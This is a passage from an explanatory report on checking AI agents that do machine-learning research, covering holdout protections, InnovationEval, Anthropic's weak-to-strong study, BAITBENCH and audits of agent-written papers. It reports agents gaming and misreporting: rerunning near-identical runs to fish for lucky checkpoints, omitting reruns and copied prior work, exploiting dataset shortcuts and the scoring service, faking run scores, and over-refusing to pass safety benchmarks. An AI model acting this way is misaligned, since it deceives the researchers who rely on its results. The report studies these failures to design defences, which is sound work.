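Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*), even for models chosen in advance. Ignoring the logarithms, halving the Ladder's guaranteed error takes eight times as much data, while a method that matched this limit would need only four times as much. The Ladder's guarantee is also weak for test sets of ordinary size, allowing an error of about 20 points with 4,000 labels and 100 submissions.

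In practice the Ladder does much better. Blum and Hardt tested a version without a fixed margin, which announces a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models. When they attacked a test set of 4,000 labels, an ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within what the best of *k* random guesses would produce. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed. The participants had overfitted very little, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm but doesn't show that it was needed.

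An agent working under the Ladder gets this protection but learns less from its runs. It can't tell a run that narrowly fell short from one that did much worse, and it never sees gains smaller than the margin. Bayesian optimisation would have almost nothing to fit its surrogate to, and ablations would be impossible because they need the score of the worse version.

Running many agents in parallel weakens the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that with *M* accounts, each with its own Ladder, the test data needed grows in proportion to *M*. Ten agents that pool their answers would need ten times as much data as one. A single Ladder with one shared best score avoids this increase.

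In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested an even stricter version on research agents built with Claude Opus. After each submission, the agent received one bit of feedback, indicating whether it had beaten the best result so far. Across eight datasets, from census tables to language modelling, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. Withholding exact scores may therefore matter little in searches that use them mainly to decide what to keep.

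Their guarantee is also tight enough to use. They allowed 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six among the remaining 49. The formula uses only the logarithm of that number, which is much smaller. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence overall, the first accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of the true value and the seventh is within 4.7.

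Neither the Ladder nor the reusable holdout protects against lucky seeds. Both measure how well a particular trained model does on new data, but not whether the method would produce an equally good model again.

### Why reused test sets have held up

Researchers have reused public test sets for years without any of these protections. Dwork and colleagues wrote in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that Kaggle's competitions frequently revealed significant overfitting to the reused test set. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a later, more reassuring study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions, which compared scores on the reused data with those on fresh data from the same source and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

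Researchers have used the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 even more heavily. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), they had reported hundreds of results on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. When other researchers collected new test images by the original procedure, accuracy fell by 11 to 14% on ImageNet and 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10. Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of the fall to differences between the old and new images. The models' ranking stayed almost the same, which suggests that the highest-ranked models were not just the luckiest, as they might have been if reuse had been the main cause.

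Small-scale tuning also does limited damage. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined published searches for cases where more tuning led to a worse choice than one the search had already found. About 60% of the searches had no such cases.

Fregonara and colleagues measured the cost of breaking the rule outright. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. For each of eight networks per benchmark, they drew 30 random configurations, picked one winner by validation score and another by test score, and repeated this 30 times with new data splits. The cost is the difference in test accuracy between the two winners:

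Δ = accuracy of the winner on test data − accuracy of the winner on validation data, both measured on the test set

On CIFAR-10, Δ was zero in 48% of the repetitions, almost always because the same configuration won both times. On a paraphrase detection task with a much smaller test set, Δ was zero in only 13%. In 20 of the 24 comparisons in the main results, the average Δ was smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions. The rankings barely changed when every network received the same treatment.

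Disclosure is not enough to justify tuning on the test set in delegated research, although Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to do it as long as they say so. Such tuning always biases scores upwards, and averaging over more repetitions reduces the noise but not the bias. As they acknowledge, a method tuned on the test set gains an unfair advantage over a competitor that isn't. They also drew their configurations at random, at most 100 at a time, so no score influenced a later run, whereas an agent may make thousands of choices, each informed by the last.

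There are several explanations for why reuse has done so little harm. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are, in effect, applying the Ladder manually. Fregonara and colleagues cite evidence that models trained for the same benchmark make similar predictions, so a thousand models amount to far fewer independent attempts. Bertran and colleagues argue that successful strategies are short combinations of familiar choices, and a short description can hold little information about the quirks of a particular test set.

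They tested this last idea by having one agent search for a good model and another summarise its strategy in a short prompt. A third agent, with no access to the validation data or the first agent's code, then built a model from that prompt. Prompts of 32 tokens were largely enough to match the original performance. A language-model recipe with about 30 non-standard choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at eight.

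The results were different when Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was over 10% better than the holdout result, and these gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short prompt. The compression test flagged every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of those that weren't overfitted. The good record of public benchmarks comes from people who mostly weren't trying to exploit them, so it may not extend to an agent under pressure to raise its score.

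### InnovationEval

Epoch AI put two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, under that kind of pressure in an evaluation called InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Each agent had to invent a new post-training technique (a way of improving a language model after its initial training) to beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

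The standard of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that human researchers had published in January 2026 and that neither model had seen. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning on code or mathematics gives a model one score per attempt, which gives little information about what went wrong. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as error messages, and turns it into a much more detailed training signal without a separate teacher model.

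Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's improvement over the baseline. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. But Sol's method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement, although Fable 5 claimed one in its write-up.

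The claim came from luck, because when the agents stopped making progress, both repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the best results. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved at different points in training). Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, but can't say how far it reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Agents in Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong study also selected favourable seeds.

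Readers of the write-ups would have been unlikely to notice this. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns briefly, for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out. Both explained their new mechanisms at length, although these contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that, according to their own reasoning, the agents had drawn on. Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups contained no direct falsehoods. The omissions were still misleading, so a person had to check every result.

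Owen and Bye also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out during the project. Both showed signs of having memorised details of the SDPO paper, so their training data probably included the answer.

- GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all the models with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name.
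- Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented another change as its main innovation, though that change added little to its score.
- Fable 5 received the text of the paper in a separate experiment, and it too fell short of the published result.

Even with the right idea, the agents had trouble making it work, so a lack of ideas wasn't their only problem. But this is one task based on one paper, and a method that is unusually hard to implement would make any agent look weak. Newer models have come out since, and Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast. The finding about reruns depends less on the agents' ability, because a stronger agent can also rerun a useless method and report its best result.

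### Rules that would have blocked the reruns

Forbidding repeated configurations, as Jain and Linares's software does, wouldn't have been enough here, because the runs were only nearly identical. An agent can get around such a rule by changing the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.001001.

A better rule fixes the number of seeds per configuration in advance and scores each configuration by its mean. Averaging reduces the effect of one lucky run, and fixing the number keeps the agent from stopping when the mean looks good. The rule should also specify which checkpoint to score, such as the last one, because picking the best of ten can inflate every run's score by chance.

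Means alone still leave a gap. An agent that submits 100 nearly identical variants with five seeds each can expect an apparent gain of 0.56 points, as the table at the start of this section shows. To remove it, the protocol needs a final round like Jain and Linares's:

1. The agent names one configuration and stops searching.
2. Software outside the agent's control trains that configuration and the baseline with fresh seeds, for example five each.
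3. The reported result is the difference between the two means, whatever it turns out to be.

For a worthless variant, the expected difference is now zero, however many runs came before. With a spread of 0.5 points between runs, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/5), or about 0.32 points, so a false gain of 1.25 points would almost certainly disappear. The final round adds ten runs to a search of 500. The protocol must allow only one final round, because an agent that can repeat it after a disappointing result is again choosing the best of many.

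If the final round uses the same test data as the search, part of the winner's score may still come from having been selected on those examples, so the final round needs new held-out data as well as new seeds. The software can also count the runs in the log and print the total at the top of the write-up, which would have exposed Sol's omission. It can't determine whether a mechanism is new or whether the agent has credited the work it copied.

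## When the score rises but the question is not answered

Fresh seeds and new held-out data would have exposed the lucky reruns in InnovationEval, but they can't expose a real gain that comes from the wrong source. Suppose most of the collision clips in the dashcam collection come from one insurer, whose cameras print the date in yellow. A classifier that detects yellow digits will score well with any seed and on new clips from the same collection, without having learned anything about collisions.

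In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic reported an alignment experiment in which agents found several such ways to get a high score. The experiment is also a leading example of successful delegation, because the agents' best score was far above the score two human researchers had reached.

### Performance gap recovered

People can judge the work of today's models fairly well, but they may be unable to judge models much more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this problem with a small model in the place of the human:

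1. Train a small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels, then let it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a large model, the strong student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model could do with perfect supervision.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

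PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose a small dashcam classifier gets 105 of 150 clips right, a large one trained on its labels gets 117, and a large one trained on correct labels gets 125. The PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. Because the formula divides by the gap, it magnifies small errors. A chance difference of four clips in the student's score, which is not unusual with 150 clips, would move the PGR by 0.2.

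A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned much about the task in earlier training, and the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained by a GPT-2-level model. An extra training term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. No method worked in every setting, and results were particularly poor for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. The research group EleutherAI later tested smaller open models. The student outperformed its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, but none of the group's changes to the training helped consistently.

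PGR is calculated from three scores and doesn't measure how the student reached its answers, so a student that got them without the teacher's help can have a perfect PGR. Calculating the ceiling also requires correct labels, which people won't have for tasks they can't judge. The purpose of the research is therefore to find a method on tasks with labels that still works on tasks without them.

### Nine agents and a scoring service

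Wen and colleagues used two open Qwen models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. They built three tasks: choosing the better of two chat replies, judging whether an answer to a mathematics problem is right, and judging whether a piece of code is right. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and one that was out of distribution, meaning drawn from a different source or a harder range of problems.

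Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel on the chat task. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and all nine shared a forum and a code store. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces. An agent could test ideas as often as it liked by sending its predictions to a remote service, which returned the PGR.

The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. Two of the study's authors had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. In the dashcam example, the agents' score would correspond to recovering more than 19 of the 20 clips, and the humans' score to recovering fewer than five.

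The comparison favours the agents in two ways. They could invent and combine methods, whereas the authors tuned existing ones, and two people can't put in 800 hours in a week. The agents also searched against the test set, so 0.97 is not a holdout result. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was essentially a validation set. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against correct labels many times, but they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of development.

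Still, luck probably doesn't explain most of a difference this large, and several of the ideas are sensible. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the teacher mislabels each kind of example. It combines that estimate with the student's predictions to correct the labels, trains the student on the corrected labels, and repeats with the improved student.

### Other datasets and a production model

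Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' ideas to the mathematics and coding tasks, allowing new hyperparameters but no changes to the method. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's companion article, reports that the best idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. This second idea relied heavily on what the student could do before training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

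A trial on a production model was less successful. The researchers applied the label-correcting idea to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. The idea depends on the untrained model giving a fairly clear judgment of which reply is better, and on these data its judgments were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these judgments too crudely, by requesting a single-letter answer with no reasoning beforehand.

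That may be right, and one failed trial doesn't show that the agents' ideas can't scale. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. If Wen and colleagues are right, nobody has reported testing the 0.97 method at production scale.

Both ideas failed because they exploited something the student already did well on the chat data. Wen and colleagues say that their agents are particularly good at discovering tricks specific to the data and the models. Such a trick can be legitimate, in that it uses the teacher and the student as intended, and it would still work with new seeds and new examples of the same task. But it doesn't show how a weak supervisor can train a strong model in general.

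### Scoring well without the teacher

Other gains didn't come from weak-to-strong supervision at all. Wen and colleagues report four kinds of reward hacking:

- **Dataset shortcuts.** On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On the coding task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model, and which models' solutions tended to be correct.
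- **Seed selection.** In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, used the best model to train the next generation and then selected again.
- **Information from the scoring service.** Each score depends on the hidden labels, so by comparing scores, agents could infer the labels of some test examples they were unsure about.
- **Running the code.** On the coding task, agents wrote tests, ran the solutions and labelled them by the outcome.

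None of the researchers had predicted any of these shortcuts, although they had worked hard to make the tasks resistant. For example, they had balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty so that difficulty alone wouldn't reveal the label. When they patched the set-up, the agents found new ways around it. The researchers restricted the main search to the chat task because the agents had found so many ways to solve the other two without using either the teacher or the student's knowledge. According to Anthropic, the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

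Both methods are reasonable ways to solve the tasks: running code to see whether it works is good programming practice, and taking the most common answer is an established way to improve accuracy in mathematics. But the researchers were using code as a stand-in for work that people can't check, so a method that checks the code directly provides no evidence about the problem they cared about.

The out-of-distribution tests missed some of the shortcuts because they also worked on the test data. For the coding task, the researchers trained on easier problems from a public collection and tested on harder ones. This would catch a method that only works on easy problems, but not one that recognises the author of a solution, if the same language models wrote the solutions to both sets. In the dashcam example, a test on night-time clips from the same insurer would still contain the yellow dates.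 An out-of-distribution test detects a shortcut only if it changes the feature the shortcut depends on, and the researcher may not know what that feature is.

Limits on submissions didn't suppress the hacks either, unless the limits were extremely tight, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks appeared. An agent that has noticed a pattern in the data needs very few scores to exploit it. The Ladder and the reusable holdout have the same weakness. They limit what an agent can learn about particular test examples, but a dataset shortcut also works on new examples.

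Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured how often agents take a shortcut when they could do without it. In one of their three tasks, the agent predicts a number *y* for each row of a table from 50 features *x*:

*y* = *βx* + *b* + noise

The first term is a pattern that an agent can learn from the features. The second, *b*, is a fixed amount for the person or device *e* that the row came from, and it does not depend on the features. The same people appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can look up a person's earlier values and average them. The hidden test set contains only new people, who have no earlier values to look up.

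Language-model judges classed 57% of final solutions from seven agents as reward hacking, and 82.5% on the task with repeated people. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the weak-to-strong study, had the highest overall rate at 76%. In half of the runs, the prompt contained only an instruction to improve the public score, so whether looking up earlier values was cheating there is debatable. In the other half, the prompt also included warnings against leakage and similar shortcuts, but the rate fell only from 60% to 54%, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

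Prasad and colleagues could detect the shortcuts because they had planted them and could leave them out of the hidden test set. On prediction tasks like the one above, the median error of hacked solutions was 1.0 higher on the hidden data than on the public data, compared with 0.01 for the other solutions. Wen and colleagues had no such list of shortcuts to remove.

### Whether better evaluations are enough

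Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research on problems with a measurable outcome is already practical, so the bottleneck is now designing evaluations. Anthropic adds that running many cheap experiments may make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising. It also hopes that a general weak-to-strong method could eventually train agents to assess work that has no clear score.

The 0.97 strongly supports the claim that agents can raise a well-defined score, but there is much less evidence that they found a general method. That evidence consists of tests of two ideas on two further datasets, where three of the four results were good, and one production trial, which had no positive result. Even a method that passed all these tests might not work on the real problem, which differs from the experimental set-up in ways that Burns and colleagues list. Future models may imitate human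 errors more easily than today's large models imitate the errors of small ones. Today's student models were also trained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks, so their knowledge may be unusually easy to bring out.

The claim also covers only work with a measurable outcome. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* counts the weak-to-strong study as work of this kind. In its own tests, agents had six days and $3,000 of model credits to answer an open research question. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half the credits. When AI reviewers pointed out design flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. Their two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The sample is small and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, but the results suggest that the success on weak-to-strong supervision depended heavily on having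 a score.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested how much the choice of measure matters. Their Claude Opus 4.8 agents retrained small models to reduce faults such as deception. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method covered:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

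One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The agents saw their score on only one benchmark, where their best method closed 71% of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other, so it did little to fix the fault itself.

The main experiments therefore used three to five benchmarks per fault and combined them with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The method above would score 20% on an ordinary average of its three results, but zero on the geometric mean. With the broader score, the top method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. So better evaluations help, as Wen and colleagues had argued.

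Protocols also have to cover what the score leaves out. A model can look safe by refusing everything, and agents exploited this when Chen and colleagues scored them on a single benchmark of harmful requests. Methods that failed a separate test for excessive refusal closed 80% of the distance on average, compared with 29% for those that passed. Some of the failing methods left the model answering as few as 6% of harmless requests.

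A weaker safeguard allowed smaller losses. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but with 200 test prompts for following instructions, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. All ten chosen methods passed, although each made its model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any single drop could be noise, but chance probably doesn't explain why all ten models got worse.

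Even the broader score became less informative as it rose. Chen and colleagues separately audited some of the methods by having one model invent scenarios and a judge rate the worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Middle of the leaderboard | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

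Almost all of the improvement in the audit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Moving from there to the top raised the score but barely changed the behaviour that the audit measured. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because the audit covered only four methods for each of two faults.

In another test, agents used the audit itself as the score. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for 60 hours of work, but the agent had tested over 50 solutions against the audit, so the audit was no longer an independent check. Anthropic notes that some faults are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that the researchers didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

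Bowkis and colleagues see this as the central difficulty. Alignment researchers cannot safely test a very advanced model by giving it the chance to cause serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, and experts can misjudge how much a substitute reveals. They give PGR as an example of a measure that people designed and agents optimised. If agents start to design the measures too, a flaw in one could affect all the research that relies on it.

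Chen and colleagues reply that their work is comparatively safe to automate because they judge fixes by an objective benchmark rather than by a fallible person's opinion. But people chose the benchmarks, and the single-benchmark teams show how much depends on that choice. If evaluation is the new bottleneck, people still do the part of the work that is hardest to check.

### Fixing the measure and fixing the steps

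Wen and colleagues fixed the measure and let the agents choose how to work. During development, they had also tried having agents follow a fixed sequence: propose ideas, plan, write code, run a small test, run the full training, analyse and repeat. Those agents did worse. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, following the sequence led to full training anyway, whereas free agents first tested the assumption with an experiment that needed little compute.

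This finding comes from development logs, and Wen and colleagues didn't confirm it at full scale. It is also about the score, so more freedom may have helped the agents find good methods, exploit shortcuts, or both.

*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial system for recommendation models whose developers also gave the agent more freedom. In their first version, code told the agent what to read, check and repair, and new kinds of papers kept requiring new branches in that code. In the later version, the agent makes these decisions itself, while software still enforces permissions, budgets and checks on the output. But the agent could then keep reading without committing to a proposal, or reopen a broad investigation after a minor comment from a reviewer. The developers therefore brought back one procedural rule, which requires the agent to submit a complete proposal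 first and then deal only with whatever is preventing its approval.

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence in favour of prescribed steps. Agents chose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. The model, training recipe and evaluation were fixed. Without prescribed steps, the agents matched or beat published selection methods within ten attempts, but they mostly adjusted the proportions of different sources. In one printed session, only two of the ten attempts tried a new kind of strategy. Giving the agents lists of strategies and summaries of papers didn't change this, but requiring them to cite, implement and adapt a published method in every attempt did. Under that rule, an agent combined two ideas into a selection method that beat the published ones with a tenth of the data.

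These results are compatible because the rules constrain different things. Wen and colleagues abandoned a fixed order of work, which agents couldn't adapt to the idea they were testing. Kang and colleagues fixed where each idea had to start, which kept agents from repeating the same small adjustments. A rule about steps seems to help when it corrects a known habit of the agents.

Neither kind of rule would have stopped the reward hacking. An agent can plan carefully, run a small test, cite a published method and still label code by running it. To prevent that, the protocol has to specify what information a method may use.

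| What the human fixes | Example from weak-to-strong supervision | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | PGR | A method raises it without using the teacher or the student's knowledge |
| The steps | Plan, small test, full training | An agent follows every step and exploits a shortcut |
| The permitted information | The teacher's labels and the student's own knowledge | Somebody has to notice when a method uses anything else |

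The last rule is difficult to enforce by reading code, but an ablation can test it. The researcher reruns the agent's method with the teacher's labels shuffled and a much weaker model in place of the student. If the method depends on either, it should lose most of its score. If it still scores 0.9, it is getting its answers from somewhere else, such as the most common answer or the result of running the code. The researcher doesn't have to guess the shortcut in advance to detect this.

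## How humans can check the results

Shuffling the teacher's labels tests one method for one kind of fault. A night of delegated work may produce 200 runs, each with its own code, and nobody has time to read them all, so the researcher has to decide what to check and in which order.

### Six checks in order

The first three checks below establish whether the log describes what happened. If it doesn't, the other checks are of little use. The holdout comes late because the researcher can use it only once. The estimates of what each check requires are rough and assume a search of 200 five-minute runs.

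| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the fixed files are unchanged | An edited evaluator or dataset | Mistakes that were in those files from the start | Seconds |
| 2. Compare the log with the computing time used | Runs missing from the log, and logged runs that never happened | Choices that need no computing, such as leaving out a bad run | Minutes |
| 3. Read the differences in the code | A missing component, an invented score, forbidden information | Mistakes that look like sensible code | An hour for the winner, days for all 200 |
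| 4. Rerun chosen results with new seeds | Lucky runs and wrongly logged scores | Bugs and shortcuts that affect every run | 50 minutes for the winner and the baseline, five seeds each |
| 5. Score the holdout once and apply the protocol's rule | Overfitting, and conclusions that don't follow from the scores | Shortcuts that also work on the holdout | Minutes, but the holdout is then used up |
| 6. Have a second agent or person follow the same protocol | Mistakes in the first agent's code, and gaps in the protocol | Mistakes that both make | As much as the original work |

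Software can do the first check by comparing file hashes, as in the radio-network project. For the second, the researcher adds up the running times in the log and compares the total with the time the machine was busy, which must come from a record that the agent can't edit. Two hundred runs of five minutes take 16.7 hours. If the machine was busy for 25 hours, the other 8.3 hours would have been enough for 100 unlogged runs. If it was busy for only eight hours, more than half of the logged runs can't have happened as described.

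Some of these checks can take place during the project. *Exploiting LLM Agents for Trustworthy AutoResearch in Wireless Communications* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which separate validators examine the output of each stage. People can approve every stage, approve only certain stages, or let the system proceed without approval within agreed limits. Checking early saves work, since noticing a wrong dataset after a five-minute first run can prevent a whole night of wasted runs.

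### Reading the code and the logs

Reading code is slow, so it is tempting to judge an agent's work by its write-up, although InnovationEval showed how misleading a write-up without direct falsehoods can be. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, studied this on a larger scale. They gave three agents 13 topics in computer science, three times each, and let them choose a question, run the experiments and write a paper. The result was 117 papers, which cost about $9 each to produce. Zhang and colleagues then had each paper judged in three ways:

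- An automated reviewer from Stanford read only the paper.
- All three agents reviewed the paper with access to its code, logs and result files, which they could read but not change.
- Two of the study's authors examined the paper, the files and the reviews together.

The scores run from 0 to 10. The last three columns give the share of papers in which human inspectors found each kind of failure.

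| Agent | Score from the paper alone | Score with code and logs | Paper doesn't match the files | Too little evidence | Work departs from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% | 33% |

Judged on the paper alone, Claude Code's work matched the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which the same reviewer scored at 5.42. But that reviewer was bad at telling good papers from weaker ones, giving accepted human papers 5.59 on average and rejected ones 5.34. After inspecting the files, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

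Scores fell when reviewers had access to the code and logs, but the reviewers also changed, so the drop doesn't measure what the files add. With access to the files, Codex gave all the papers an average score of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave 5.69. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer with access, Claude Code's score would have risen to 6.2. The human inspection is better evidence, since anyone can check whether a number in a paper matches the results file.

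Zhang and colleagues call the mismatches "fabricated results", but the category also includes papers that misstate a setting, so 77% isn't the share with invented numbers. One of Claude Code's papers reported tests on 87 benchmark programs when the files covered only 20. Papers with too little evidence typically used one small dataset, one model or one seed. A departure from the plan might be a baseline or an ablation that the agent planned but never ran. A protocol written by a human can prevent thin evidence by fixing the number of datasets and seeds. It can't prevent mismatches or departures from the plan, so somebody has to check the files for those.

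The time an agent took is a weaker clue to whether its papers match their files. Kimi Code averaged 4.1 hours per paper and had a higher rate of mismatches than Claude Code, which averaged 13.0 hours. But Codex averaged only 6.8 hours, and its papers matched their files best.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether logs and code help a reviewer find flaws in AI-written research. To keep the comparison fair, they used the same automated auditor with and without these files. For each of four common flaws, such as training on test data, they collected 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. They planted some of the flaws themselves. From the paper alone, the auditor was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time.

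The better auditor caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten is flawed, the share of flags that are correct is

0.1 × 0.78 / (0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9 × 0.30) ≈ 22%

A flag therefore justifies having a person read the code, but not rejecting the result. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, so newer models probably raise fewer false alarms.

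Luo and colleagues also found faults that the papers didn't reveal. They asked two AI-scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, to learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. They had secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method that learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 97% or more. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't say so.

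Any researcher could easily set a known ceiling like this as a check, but it catches only faults that raise the score. One Agent Laboratory run also used invented data and scored 66%, below the ceiling of 70%, so the score didn't look wrong. The substitution appeared in the log, with faster prototyping as the stated reason, but not in the paper.

Another fault was in how the system chose which experiment to report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 then picked that experiment 49% of the time, although it had never done so with the original scores. A reader of the system's paper would see a good test score but could not tell that the system had used it to choose the experiment. An agent that deliberately distorted its results could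 also distort its log, and Luo and colleagues warn that their methods may miss flaws that don't appear in the logs.

### Which runs to rerun

Suppose 10 of the 200 runs have a wrong score in the log, and the researcher reruns 20 runs chosen at random. The chance of including at least one faulty run is

1 − C(190, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 66%

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If only the winning run is faulty, the chance is just 20/200, or 10%.

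| Runs repeated at random | Chance of finding a fault if 10 runs are faulty | If only the winner is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66% | 10% |
| 50 | 95% | 25% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% |

The researcher must always rerun the winner, the baseline, and any runs that the agent left out, such as the dashcam run with 107 correct clips. The baseline is included because a baseline score that is too low makes any winner look good. After these, the researcher reruns a random sample to test the log in general.

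If all 20 random reruns agree with the log, as many as 26 of the 200 runs could still be faulty, at the usual 95% confidence. The figures hold only if a rerun always exposes a fault. If it exposes one only half the time, the 66% falls to 40%.

The best first check is to rerun the winning configuration with its original seed. The score should be almost identical, and if it isn't, the log or the code is wrong. Rerunning it with new seeds then shows whether the result was luck.

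In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Kimi Code wrote a program that contained preset results and produced the score of each "run" by adding random variation to them. Rerunning the program would not have exposed this, even with new seeds, because the scores would have varied slightly, as they do in real training. Only someone who read the code could have noticed that the program did no training.

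A rerun also doesn't show how the agent chose a configuration. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a researcher who uses a language model to label data and keeps rewording the prompt until a test comes out significant. Anyone who reruns the final prompt on the same model may well get the same result, because the researcher selected the prompt for producing it. A reader needs the log to find the rejected prompts.

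### Applying the rule to the scores

Once the holdout scores are available, the researcher should apply the protocol's rule to them before reading the agent's summary. This takes a minute, and an experiment on data analysis shows why it is worth doing.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The data came from an earlier project in which 73 human teams studied the same question. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times, from research design to written conclusion. With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded in favour of the hypothesis twice and Codex three times.

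The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code now found support in 18 of 20 runs, and Codex in five, up from three. But Claude Code's estimates had hardly changed. The average share that were statistically significant in the predicted direction rose from 19% to 26%, which could be chance. Merely telling the agents that they believed in the hypothesis had little effect on either.

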